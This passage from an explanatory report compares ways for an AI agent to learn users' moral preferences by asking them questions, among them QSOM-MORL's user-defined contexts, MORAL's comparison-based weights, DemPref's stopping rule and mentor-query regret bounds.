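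However, the groups were far too small, because two situations fell into separate contexts if they differed in any one of the five labels. The agent met 1,826 different lists of labels over 10,000 steps. With one question per list, it would have asked a question at about 18% of steps, which Chaput considered far too many. About 55% of the lists occurred only once, so the agent would never have reused roughly a thousand of the user's answers. Only 10% occurred more than ten times.

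Chaput then tried AING, a clustering algorithm that forms groups as the data arrive. It compares each new dilemma with the centres of the existing groups. If a centre is close enough, the dilemma joins that group and the centre moves slightly towards it. Otherwise the dilemma becomes the centre of a new group. The algorithm sets the threshold for "close enough" automatically.

This also failed, perhaps because dilemmas arrive in a scattered order. One might occur in a corner of the observation space and the next in the opposite corner, so the algorithm kept starting new groups. By the time a dilemma appeared near an earlier one, there were so many centres that the automatic distance no longer worked, and that dilemma got its own group too. Chaput could have changed the distance formula to force larger groups, but he feared the agent would then learn groupings that meant nothing to the user.

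A single distance also makes every group a sphere, which may not match how people divide up situations. On a scale from 0 to 1, an hour is about 0.04, so a sphere around 2:00 that is wide enough to include 3:00 must also treat a comfort of 50% like one of 46%. A user may see no difference between the two hours but find the house too cold below 50%. Chaput decided that only the user could say where such boundaries are. Chaput and colleagues add that designers cannot tune the distance in advance, because two users may disagree about whether the same two dilemmas are alike.

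With boxes, a user can set a tight limit on comfort and a loose one on the hour, but only for things the agent observes. If none of the 11 numbers records the date, the user can't draw one box for January and another for July, even though the difference between winter and summer was the reason for having contexts. A user whose answer depends on something the agent doesn't observe, such as a guest in the spare room, can only draw a very narrow box and expect to answer again.

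### What the agent repeats

Without the lists of labels, Chaput's method loses the guarantee they provided. The agent stores an action but not the reasons for choosing it. Another situation in the same box may match different prototypes, so the stored action can have different interests there from those the user saw.

Suppose the user chose to heat from the battery when this offered 0.65 on well-being and 0.55 on the environment. In another situation inside the box, the same action might offer only 0.4 and 0.4, while heating from the grid offers 0.55 and 0.5. Neither action meets the thresholds of 0.6, so the situation is still a dilemma. It matches the context, so the agent heats from the battery, although heating from the grid is better on both values. If the agent had asked, the user would not have seen the battery option. The agent could avoid this by checking whether another action now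 dominates the stored one and asking again if so, but it would then ask more questions.

The agent also checks its contexts only after it has found a dilemma. If some action meets the thresholds in a situation inside the box, the agent makes its own choice and ignores the user's earlier one. For example, the house may heat from the battery at 2:00 and from the grid at 3:00 because the grid became slightly cleaner and an action that uses it met the thresholds. The user may have thought of both times as a single context.

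Boxes can also overlap. The agent asks only when a dilemma lies outside every existing box, but the box the user draws in reply may extend into an older one. If the agent checks boxes in order of creation and applies the first match, it uses the older answer where the two overlap, even if the user meant the newer answer to replace it.

Storing an action does have an advantage over storing weights. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the final chapter of Chaput's thesis, points out that weights assume the user can trade one moral value against another at a numerical rate. Someone who thinks no amount of money makes up for an unfair share of energy can still choose an action. But the agent learns very little from that choice about what the user cares about. After 42 answers it has 42 boxes and can infer nothing about a situation just outside all of them.

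### Forty-two questions in 10,000 steps

Chaput lacked the time and resources to recruit a panel of lay users, so he ran one simulation with one agent and answered the questions himself. Afterwards he counted how many dilemmas each context covered and how many remained uncovered at each step. The thesis chapter and the conference paper both report the result.

The agent asked its first question at the first step, when its observations were mostly default values such as zero. The context Chaput created in response had such narrow bounds that no other situation fell within them. The context he created at the next step covered about 400 dilemmas, and the one after that about 800. The agent asked most of its 42 questions in the first 50 steps, and the rest only occasionally.

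Over the whole run, the agent asked questions at 0.42% of steps. Most of the 42 questions, meaning at least 22, came in the first 50 steps, so the agent asked at 44% or more of those steps and at no more than about 0.2% of the rest. If each step lasted an hour, the user would face at least 22 questions in roughly the first two days. Someone who has just installed the system and expects to set it up may tolerate that, though questions at night would be harder to accept.

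The agent's 45 actions and their interests were frozen throughout, so the fall in questions does not show that it got better at heating the building. The only difference between step 10 and step 9,000 was that it had more stored answers.

The user largely controls how many questions the agent asks. If Chaput had left every slider at full range when the agent first asked, one answer would have settled the entire simulation, for a query rate of 0.01%, whereas closing every slider around the current situation would have made the agent ask almost every time. The figure of 42 depends on how broadly one expert drew his boxes and how similar the simulated situations were. It shows that a user can cover 10,000 dilemmas with a modest number of answers, but finding out how many questions a typical household would face would require testing the system with people who did not design it.

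Lower thresholds would probably have reduced the number of questions further, though not necessarily, because one answer can make later questions unnecessary. Suppose the user would draw a large box at step 5 that also covers the dilemmas at steps 20 and 30. If a lower threshold lets the agent act alone at step 5, it asks at step 20 instead. If the user then draws a small box that doesn't cover the dilemma at step 30, the agent has to ask again, so it asks two questions instead of one.

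### Whether the reused answers were right

Nobody measured whether Chaput would have endorsed the 9,958 decisions the agent based on his earlier answers. To check, he could have made a random sample of them again himself, without seeing what the agent had chosen. If he had disagreed with the agent in 10% of the sample, asking him only 42 questions would have meant about a thousand decisions he didn't want.

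The thesis chapter does set out a way to study this without human participants. It defines three artificial users who settle dilemmas by fixed rules:

- The "flexible ecologist" chooses what is best for the environment among the actions that offer enough comfort. If none does, this user maximises comfort.
- The "activist ecologist" chooses the most comfortable of the actions that are good enough for the environment. If none is, this user gives up comfort and does what is best for the environment.
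- The "contextualized budget" user saves money by day and maximises comfort by night, as someone might whose electricity is cheaper at night.

Because the rules are explicit, a researcher could compute what each user would have chosen at every step and count how often the agent chose differently. The chapter describes this plan but gives no results.

Such a test would also need a rule for drawing boxes, and the outcome would depend heavily on that rule. If the budget user's night starts at 22:00, the agent might ask at 23:00 and learn that the user prefers comfort. With a box from 18:00 to midnight, the agent also applies this answer between 18:00 and 22:00, when the user would rather save money. A box from 22:00 to midnight avoids this mistake, but the agent has to ask again sooner. Running the test with several box sizes, and counting errors as well as questions, would show how many more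 errors the agent makes for each question it saves.

In *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, Chaput describes the system as a proof of concept that is not ready for real use, and calls for field experiments to check whether people consider its decisions correct. He suggests a comparative moral Turing test, in which judges read descriptions of what a human and a machine did and say whether one seems less moral. The machine passes if the judges don't pick it significantly more often than the human. This test would be useful for checking the agent's general conduct, but it is poorly suited to reused answers because it doesn't check whether an action matches the user's preferences. Every judge might consider it moral to leave a bedroom at 17 °C to save energy, even if the user would not have chosen that on that particular night.

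### How broad the boxes have to be

A simple calculation illustrates why errors are a serious possibility. It is only an illustration, because it makes assumptions about the observations that the simulator does not satisfy. Suppose each of the 11 observations is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range and is independent of the others. A box that spans a fraction s of every range then covers a fraction s¹¹ of all situations. The context that Chaput created at the second step covered about 400 of 10,000 dilemmas, or 4%. Solving

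s¹¹ = 0.04

gives s ≈ 0.75, so the box would have to span about 75% of every range. For the hour, this means 18 hours out of 24. An answer that the user gave with 2:00 in mind could still apply at seven in the evening.

A narrower box that spans half of every range covers only 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%, of situations. The user would need 2,048 such boxes to cover them all, more than the 1,826 groups that Chaput had rejected as too many.

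The user can also set narrow limits on a few observations and ignore the rest. Limiting only the hour and the battery charge, each to a fifth of its range, gives a box that also covers 4% of situations. The hour must then fall within a window of just under five hours, but the same answer applies whatever the other nine observations are, including how much energy the neighbourhood has. A user who was happy to take energy from the local grid when there was plenty might object to taking it during a shortage, when a neighbour would go without.

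Observations in the simulator are not independent or evenly spread. Some situations are common and others never occur, so a box can capture many dilemmas without being so wide. Chaput's boxes may have been narrower than 75% on most observations. But he was looking at only one dilemma when he drew a box that would cover 400. As a remedy, he proposes in the thesis's final chapter that the agent could learn a model of its environment, so that users could try out their preferences in simulation and see the consequences before relying on them.

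### What other users made of it

People outside the team have since tried a mock version of the system. *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines* (Chaput, 2025), a talk in French, reported on a usability questionnaire that the team had run the year before. Respondents read a description of the smart grid and set their ethical thresholds and the threshold for filtering out similar actions. Then, for each of four invented situations, they said whether they agreed with the system's classification of it as a dilemma or not, looked at the possible actions, picked one, and defined a context.

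Respondents found the system hard to configure because there was a lot to read, and many struggled to put numbers on their ethical demands before seeing a concrete case. One suggested that the system infer people's preferences from their choices instead. Most research on preference elicitation does this, but Chaput warned that people often deceive themselves about ethics.

Most respondents wanted the situations treated as dilemmas, with 75 responses favourable (about 82%) and 17 not favourable. One respondent didn't trust an ethical evaluation by the system and preferred to decide personally. Another wanted the decision automated and wrote, "J'ai autre chose à faire!" (I have other things to do!). Chaput concluded that designers should keep people involved in the decisions but also provide for those who would rather not be.

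The slides give the number of responses but not the number of people. If each person gave at most one response per situation, the 92 responses came from at least 23 people. Stating a preference also took them little effort. Someone who answers four questions in one sitting may well want to decide everything personally, but feel differently after the twentieth question in two days. The figures show that many people want a say in such decisions, but not how often they would tolerate being asked. The slides also don't report results on the contexts that respondents defined, which would have shown whether lay users define them broadly or narrowly.

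Respondents also wanted to edit the actions themselves, for example to consume a bit less than any of the options. Chaput saw a problem with this, because the agent's estimates assume particular later actions. The agent might buy energy in the afternoon to fill the battery for the evening. If the user then edited the evening's action so that the battery stayed full, the purchase would be pointless and the estimate that justified it would be wrong. The agent would also have no learned interests for the edited action, so it couldn't show the user how well that action serves each value.

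The publication list of Acceler-AI, the French research project that helped fund QSOM-MORL, includes no full paper on the questionnaire. This is weak evidence that no such paper exists, because the list omits a 2026 paper that the project funded.

### Changing an answer

People may also change their minds about an answer. Chaput's thesis chapter treats this as technically easy, since a context is only a set of bounds and an action, and the user could replace either. The interface for doing so doesn't exist yet, and designing it would take some thought, because after the test the agent held 42 contexts with 22 bounds each, or 924 numbers. A user who dislikes something the house did last night would first have to find out which context caused it. The agent records which dilemmas matched each context, so it could show the user the right one.

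Chaput and colleagues also suggest combining the user's judgement with automatic clustering. The agent would suggest an existing context for a new dilemma, and the user could accept or reject the suggestion, merge two contexts or split one. Confirming a suggestion is less work than setting 22 sliders, although users in a hurry may accept suggestions without thinking. The proposal to put dilemmas on a list for later could also help, because a user who reviews ten together at a convenient time can compare them and see where the boundaries between contexts should go, which is difficult with a single case.

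Stored actions may also become unusable if the agent returns to the bootstrap phase to learn better ones. An answer such as "action 7 of profile 3" may then refer to a different action or to none, and the user might have to answer all 42 questions again. Chaput considers storing a formula instead, such as "choose the action that maximises well-being", which would still make sense with a new set of actions. Writing a formula would be harder for users than picking an action, so he suggests that the agent could learn formulas from the user's choices. The agent might then also apply a preference outside the boxes the user has drawn, but this would add a risk of generalising wrongly.

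Such long-term adaptation is one of the main aims of Acceler-AI, a project that runs from 2023 to 2027. Timon Deschamps is writing his doctoral thesis within the project at LIRIS, a laboratory in Lyon. The laboratory's page *Thesis of Timon Deschamps* names the jury and gives 7 November 2026 as the estimated end date. It gives no defence date, and the LIRIS staff page lists him as a doctoral student, so he had probably not defended the thesis by early October 2026.

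Part of the thesis covers preferences that change over time. *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commuter whose self-driving car normally has to be comfortable before it may go faster. In an emergency, the commuter cares mainly about speed. The car can't stop to learn a new way of driving from scratch, so it should reuse what it learned under the old preference.

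The team represents each preference as a utility function, which combines the scores on all objectives into one number for the user's satisfaction. The function need not be a weighted sum. For instance, it can require a minimum level of comfort, below which extra speed adds no satisfaction. The agent tries to satisfy the user on each occasion, not just on average. A car that maximises speed for half the year and comfort for the other half has good averages on both, but a passenger who wants a minimum of each is dissatisfied every day.

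The method divides the space of possible scores into a grid and computes the average utility in each cell, a number between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the weights of the agent's neural network by these numbers, so a network weight of 0.8 paired with a cell of utility 0.25 acts as a weight of 0.2. Similar preferences produce similar grids and therefore use much the same parts of the network, so what the agent learns under one preference helps it with similar ones. The grid must fit within a layer of the network, which makes it coarse when there are many objectives. A layer with 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights has room for 64 divisions per objective with two objectives, 16 with three, and only 4 with six.

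Deschamps and colleagues tested the method in four standard simulated environments. In one, an agent moves through four rooms and collects three types of object. After training on a sequence of 20 preferences, it averaged a utility of 0.77 on a separate set of 100 preferences, compared with 0.51 for the same algorithm without the method. The gains were small in two other environments. In the fourth, which has six objectives, the method made practically no difference (0.27 with and without it), because the agents got stuck in the behaviour they had learned for the first preference.

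The team generated all these preferences by computer, and no human users took part. The agent also received the full utility function each time the function changed. The method can therefore help an agent act on a new preference, but the agent can't detect that the user has changed their mind or find out what they want now. In a household, someone would still have to supply the new function, and respondents to Chaput's questionnaire found it hard to set even one threshold per value.

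## How MORAL learns weights from comparisons

QSOM-MORL can't apply an answer outside the context the user defined for it. If an agent instead learned how much weight the user gives to each moral value, every answer would help it in every context. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) tried this in *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning), a year before the conference paper on QSOM-MORL appeared. The agent first learns several reward functions from demonstrations. It then asks one person to compare pairs of the agent's behaviours, and uses the answers to work out how to weight those reward functions.

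### Rewards from demonstrations

In QSOM-MORL, designers write the arguments that produce each reward, whereas MORAL needs only experts who show the agent what to do. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the experts' behaviour.

The version in MORAL trains two neural networks against each other. An imitator tries to act like the expert, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given action came from the expert and not from the imitator. The discriminator computes this probability as

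D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π),

where f is a score it has learned for the action in that situation and π is the probability that the imitator would take the action. The imitator's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, so it earns more for actions that could pass for the expert's. As the imitator improves, the discriminator has to refine f to tell the two apart. When training ends, MORAL keeps f as the expert's reward function.

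The agent repeats this for each expert. For example, it would learn one reward function from a comfort-loving expert and another from a thrifty one. Designers can also add a hand-written reward for the agent's main task. MORAL divides each learned reward by the total that its imitator collects, so that the rewards have similar scales. Without this step, a single answer could have too much influence. If two options differ in utility by 2, the user has a 12% chance of picking the worse one under the Bradley–Terry model. If they differ by 20, the chance is about two in a billion, so one mistake by the user would practically rule out the correct weights.

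When Peschl and colleagues trained new agents on the learned rewards, performance dropped, which suggests that the rewards depend partly on the imitator that helped to produce them. The rewards may therefore misjudge behaviour that neither the expert nor the imitator tried. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that rewards inferred from good behaviour may rank imperfect options badly, and they cite MORAL among the methods to which this applies.

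### Updating a belief about weights

In the second stage, the agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible list of weights. At the start, all lists are equally likely, provided that no weight is negative and the squares of the weights add up to at most 1. The agent then repeats three steps. It trains for a while with the average weights under its current belief, shows the user two examples of its recent behaviour and asks which is better, and updates the belief with the answer. If w is a list of weights and q₁, …, qₙ are the answers so far, the updated belief is

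p(w | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ p(w) × p(q₁ | w) × … × p(qₙ | w).

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each answer, using the weighted sum of an option's rewards as that option's utility.

Suppose the agent considers only two candidate sets of weights and assigns them equal probability. One gives well-being a weight of 0.8 and the environment 0.2, and the other reverses these weights. The agent shows the user a warm week, which scores 4 on well-being and 1 on the environment, and a frugal week, which scores 2 on both.

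| Candidate | Utility of warm week | Utility of frugal week | Probability that the user picks the warm week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort first | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Environment first | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The user picks the warm week. Multiplying each candidate's starting probability of 0.5 by its prediction gives 0.40 and 0.20, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. The average weight on well-being rises from 0.5 to 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the agent trains with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 until the next answer. If the user had picked the frugal week, the probability of comfort first would have fallen to 0.25.

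The agent scores each pair of behaviours by the probability of the user's less likely answer under its current belief, and looks for the pair with the highest score. The comparison of the two weeks scores 0.4, because that is the probability the agent assigns to the user picking the frugal week. If one week beat the other by 2 on both objectives, both candidates would give the same answer a probability of 0.88, so the comparison would score only 0.12. Searching all possible pairs would take too long, so MORAL samples pairs from its recent behaviour during training and keeps the one with the highest score.

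*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) had already identified a flaw in this rule, which is known as volume removal. Two identical options get the maximum score, 0.5, although the answer would teach the agent nothing. Two different options that the user likes equally also score 0.5. Volunteers in the same study compared behaviours of a simulated car, a simulated throwing robot and a real robot arm, and found questions chosen by volume removal harder to answer than those chosen by expected information. MORAL's random sampling makes exact duplicates unlikely but doesn't prevent near-ties.

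Peschl and colleagues also proved which policy is best for a given list of weights, assuming that all rewards come from experts, the weights add up to 1, and the agent gets a small bonus for varying its behaviour. The best policy minimises the weighted sum of its departures from each expert's behaviour. They measure departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For expert i, it equals a constant plus the expected sum of log π − rᵢ over all steps, where π is the agent's policy and rᵢ is that expert's reward. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of these divergences is a constant plus the expected sum of log π minus the weighted rewards. Minimising it is the same as maximising the expected weighted reward plus the bonus. In effect, the user's answers determine which expert the agent should resemble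 most.

### Twenty-five answers in two small worlds

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two grid worlds without human participants. They used trained agents to produce the demonstrations and a fixed rule to answer the questions.

In the first world, Emergency, an agent has 75 steps to escort six lost people out of a 6 × 6 grid and to fight a fire by standing on the cell with the extinguisher. A hand-written reward covers the fire, and the agent learns from 50 demonstrations to value rescue. The simulated user prefers whichever run saves more people and breaks ties by time spent at the extinguisher. After 25 answers, MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. After only 10 answers, it consistently saved everyone but spent less time fighting the fire.

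The team compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which learns a single reward function from comparisons alone. An agent trained this way with 1,000 answers saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps on the fire.

The second world, Delivery, is a 16 × 16 grid where the agent has 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles, and can break vases by stepping on them. One expert helps people, the other cleans, and both avoid vases. The simulated user wants a certain ratio of deliveries to help to cleaning, such as 3:1:1, and picks whichever of two runs comes closer to it. The team tested every ratio made from the numbers 1 to 3. With 25 answers each, most agents came very close to their target ratio. The more they favoured deliveries, the more vases they broke, because the hand-written delivery reward ignored vases. The other method had 5,000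 answers for each ratio it was tested on and matched the ratios only loosely.

The difference between 25 answers and thousands exaggerates MORAL's advantage. MORAL already had demonstrations and a hand-written reward, so it only had to learn two or three weights, while its competitor had to learn an entire reward function. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that this helped MORAL. In Delivery, they also could not give the competitor the same feedback, because MORAL had learned about vases from the experts, not the answers, so the simulated user preferred whichever run came closer to MORAL's results. The competitor was therefore learning to copy MORAL and could hardly have outperformed it.

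Another test shows how much MORAL relies on its experts. The team trained an agent only on the rewards of the two Delivery experts and had the simulated user always favour the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both experts avoid them and no mixture of their rewards favours breaking them. This protects against a malicious user if every expert behaves safely. But it also means that a well-meaning user can't correct a fault that all the experts share, such as letting the bedroom go cold, no matter how many comparisons the user answers.

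The agent matched the user's ratings less well when it asked about random pairs, and 50 random questions did worse than 25. The team also replaced some of the user's answers with random ones. Errors rose sharply when 10% of the answers were random, then grew more slowly. With 30% random answers, well-chosen questions still did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. A random answer to a comparison is right half the time, so even at 30%, only about 15% of the answers were wrong. The test also didn't cover errors that follow a pattern, such as those of someone who answers one way by day and another at night.

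The designers fix the number of questions in advance, and MORAL asks them at even intervals throughout training, so it does not ask less often as it learns. In Delivery, 25 questions over 8 million steps come to one every 320,000 steps, or every 6,400 runs. The schedule does not depend on how well the agent has learned the weights, so the agent may keep asking after it has learned them or stop before it has.

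### When another question is not worth asking

Robotics research offers a way for the agent to decide when it has asked enough questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) presented a stopping rule that was later used in DemPref, the method in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), includes the rule in its description of DemPref.

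Like MORAL, DemPref starts with demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. In three simulated tasks, a robot had learned as much after one demonstration and 10 answers as it had after 20 to 35 answers with no demonstration. To choose each question, the robot estimates how much information about the weights each possible question would add, then subtracts a penalty for asking it. It asks the question with the highest result, and stops asking for good once every result is negative. The penalty can reflect how long the question takes to answer or how many similar ones the user has already seen.

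In the earlier example, suppose that comparing the warm and frugal weeks is the best question available, that asking it carries a penalty equivalent to 0.05 bits, and that the user always picks the warm week.

| Answers so far | Probability of comfort first | Expected information from the next answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.114 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.053 |
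| 4 | 0.94 | 0.030 |

The agent asks four questions and then stops, because the benefit of a fifth answer would not justify asking for it. If the user's answers were mixed, the agent would be less certain and would ask more questions. The number of questions therefore depends on how clear the answers are, which is an improvement on MORAL's fixed number of 25.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* includes a theorem that the robot should stop asking questions exactly when the best result is negative. However, the calculation considers only one question at a time, and the paper notes that choosing questions this way has no general guarantee of good learning.

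It is also hard to set the cost of an interruption in bits. To test the stopping rule, the team used 100 simulated users to choose a cost that would end the questions at about the point where learning levelled off. It then tried the rule on 100 other simulated users in four simulated tasks, and the robot stopped asking at close to the best moment. These results show that the rule works once someone has chosen a suitable cost, but not what cost would suit a real person interrupted in the middle of the night. In a separate study with a real robot arm, 15 volunteers each answered 15 comparisons. They preferred the resulting robot to one that had learned from five demonstrations alone, but they did not find it easier to train, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

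Information about the weights may also be useless. An agent that is unsure whether a user's weight on comfort is 0.70 or 0.75 could learn more by asking another question, but the answer wouldn't affect its decision if it would heat the house in either case. The calculation in the first section, which compared the burden of an interruption with the harm of a wrong decision, avoids this problem, but it requires the agent to know which decisions it will face.

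### A user with two sets of priorities

Both MORAL and DemPref assume that one list of weights describes the user in every situation. The "contextualized budget" user from Chaput's thesis, who puts cost first by day and comfort first at night, does not fit this assumption. Suppose heating for an hour scores 3 on comfort and 0 on cost, while idling scores 0 on comfort and 3 on cost. The user picks heating at night, which requires a larger weight on comfort, and idling by day, which requires a larger weight on cost, so no single list of weights can fit both choices.

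The agent would treat the contradictory answers as evidence for equal weights, without detecting the contradiction. Suppose it starts with three equally likely candidates, with weights on comfort and cost of 0.8 and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.8. Under equal weights, every answer has a probability of 0.5, so one night answer and one day answer together have a probability of 0.25. Under the comfort-first weights, the night answer has a probability of 0.86 and the day answer 0.14, so the pair has a probability of 0.12. The pair is equally unlikely under the cost-first weights. After ten answers by day and ten at night, equal weights are over 1,300 times as likely as either alternative.

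The agent is now almost certain that the user doesn't care, although the user had a firm preference every time. DemPref's rule would stop the questions here because further answers could hardly change the agent's belief. If all the questions had come at night, the agent would instead have become confident that comfort always comes first, which would be wrong during the day.

Comparing longer stretches of behaviour doesn't help, because MORAL adds up the rewards over each stretch. A warm night followed by a cheap day has the same totals as a cheap night followed by a warm day. Every list of weights therefore gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen, so the agent learns nothing from the answer, even though this user would always choose the warm night.

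The contradiction disappears if the model includes the time of day. A weighted sum can easily represent this user if comfort and cost each have separate objectives for night and day. MORAL might learn part of this distinction in its first stage, because the rewards it learns depend on the situation. An expert who heats only at night would teach it to value warm nights. But the agent would then follow the expert's view of when comfort matters, and the user could only decide how much weight to give that expert.

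More objectives also mean more weights to learn. The household in the first section, with 120 combinations of temperature, time, price and illness, would need 240 weights instead of two, one each for comfort and cost in every combination. Twenty-five answers could not determine them all unless the agent knew which combinations to treat alike. The user could define the contexts, as in QSOM-MORL, and the agent could learn a list of weights within each. One answer would then help the agent choose among new actions in the same context, which a stored action can't do.

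Sometimes the right choice depends on what has already happened. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery truck that serves two clients, neither of which the company can neglect. With fixed weights, the truck always favours the same client, or has no preference between them. The company wants it to favour whichever client has had fewer deliveries so far. Similarly, a household may accept two cold nights to save energy but not a third.

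### Groups of users and users who steer the search

Later work has moved away from assuming a single user with fixed weights. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024), which cites MORAL, is about adjusting to changing preferences. Two more recent projects involve users in different ways.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) learn from a whole society at once by asking people to compare courses of events on each value and overall. They assume that people largely agree on what a value means but differ in how important it is to them. Their algorithm therefore learns one shared reward function per value and sorts people into groups, each with its own weights and policy. It alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers and adjusting the rewards and weights to fit the answers better. As the agents learn, the algorithm keeps collecting answers about new behaviour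 from randomly chosen members of the society.

The team tested this on 15 simulated people in a firefighting task and 28 in a driving task. In the firefighting task, the algorithm found four or five groups, and the group's weights matched about 97% of each person's overall preferences in comparisons the algorithm had not used. In the driving task, it found four to six groups, although the simulated people had 14 different sets of weights, and the match was about 91%. Someone whose priorities are unusual for their group would get an agent that follows the group's priorities instead of theirs in some decisions.

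The method needs many answers from users before the agents start learning. Each simulated person makes 100 comparisons on every value and another 100 overall, for a total of 300 in the firefighting task, which has two values, and 400 in the driving task, which has three. The team notes that its method needs more data for new people than some alternatives do, so belonging to a group doesn't save newcomers much effort. The team says that real applications will require fewer questions during learning. It also leaves weights that depend on context to future work, so the budget user would be as much of a problem for this method as for MORAL.

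In *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, the user steers the search for policies instead of stating what matters. The algorithm trains a population of agents. In each round, the user looks at the scores of the best agents and picks a favourite. The algorithm then continues only with agents that score above a lower limit, or equal to it, on every objective. If the favourite scores z on an objective, the limit is z − δ√|z|, where δ controls the slack. With δ = 0.5, a favourite that scores 4 sets a limit of 3. Users who change their minds can return to an older policy in a later round. Because users see what is achievable before they choose, this method might suit the respondents to Chaput's questionnaire who struggled to put numbers on their demands in advance.

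Zeng compared the method with the same search run without a user's guidance. In a task where a car has to climb a hill quickly but with little fuel, the guided search found a policy that put speed first after 2.9 million steps on average. The unguided search didn't find one within 5 million steps in any of its five attempts. But the guided search took longer to find a balanced policy (2.4 million steps against 2.0 million). In a harder task with a running robot, the guided search failed to find a fast policy in four of five attempts, while the unguided search failed once.

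The limits had cut off the search too early, and the simulated user kept picking the same favourite even though nothing improved. Zeng points out that a person might have noticed the lack of progress and picked something else. But a person would also have to choose in every round of a long training process, and Zeng did not study how soon they would tire of it.

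## Guarantees that questions to a mentor become rare

QSOM-MORL and MORAL asked few questions in their tests, but neither has a proof that an agent can ask rarely and still act as the user would want. Learning theorists have proved such results for a simpler version of the problem, in which an agent faces a series of situations and in each either acts alone or asks a mentor, a human whose answer it takes to be right. Some of the agent's mistakes are irreversible. The agent succeeds if it rarely asks and still does almost as well as if it had followed the mentor at every step.

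### Measuring the agent against its mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem. It uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a discriminatory prison sentence. In a house, it might be a pipe that freezes and bursts because the heating was off.

Let x_t be the situation at step t, y_t the agent's action, and π(x_t) the action the mentor would take. Each action has a probability μ_t of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these probabilities over a run of T steps gives the chance of getting through the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

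regret = μ₁(x₁, π(x₁)) × … × μ_T(x_T, π(x_T)) − μ₁(x₁, y₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

Learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per step approaches zero. By that standard, 1,000 mistakes in a million steps are acceptable. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, chance of avoiding one. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as runs get longer. This is possible because an agent that expects a longer run can be more careful at every step.

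The mentor need not be perfect, but a bad one makes the guarantee worthless. If the mentor has a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, they have only about a 0.005% chance of avoiding one for a million steps, so an agent that always fails has almost no regret compared with the mentor.

The agent never observes the probabilities μ_t, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. This suits ethical dilemmas, where the agent gets no signal afterwards that it chose wrongly. For example, nothing tells a heating controller that it should have saved the energy instead. It also means nobody has to put a number on the harm for the guarantee to hold.

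The agent's query rate, the share of steps on which it asks a question, must also vanish, meaning that it approaches zero as runs get longer. For example, if the number of questions grows as the square root of the number of steps, the agent asks 100 questions in 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 in a million (0.1%). The total keeps growing, so the agent never stops asking entirely. At one decision an hour, 10,000 steps take about 14 months and a million take about 114 years.

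### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues proved that, without further conditions, an agent whose query rate approaches zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. This means that in the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The result holds even if the situations are random and the agent knows all of them in advance.

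The proof constructs a world that is hard to learn. Suppose the agent meets a million situations, each a random number between 0 and 1, and asks 1,000 questions. The range is divided into about 31,600 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and riskiest in the middle, where it has a 1 in 63,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

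The agent can't use an answer from one section to infer anything about the others. It never asks in 97% of sections, so it has to guess there, and on average it is wrong half the time. It therefore takes about 484,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 126,000. The chance that all of them turn out well is about e^−3.8, or 2%.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would do so little harm that an agent that always acted wrongly would still have at least a 61% chance of getting through.

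### Two conditions on the mentor

The positive result needs two conditions. One is local generalisation, which means that the mentor's answer in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation. Formally, there is a number L such that

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for all situations x and x′. With L = 1, copying an answer from a situation 0.01 away changes the risk by at most 0.01. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

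The hard-to-learn world satisfies this condition, but its mentor has no simple policy, because a separate coin toss decides the right action in each section. The other condition is therefore that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and can learn. Plaut and colleagues offer two versions of this condition, based on two standard measures of a class's complexity.

The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class of rules contains every possible combination of answers. For rules of the form "heat below a certain temperature", it is 1. Either answer is possible at 17 °C, but any such rule that heats at 19 °C also heats at 17 °C. A finite VC dimension is enough for the guarantee if no narrow range of situations comes up too often.

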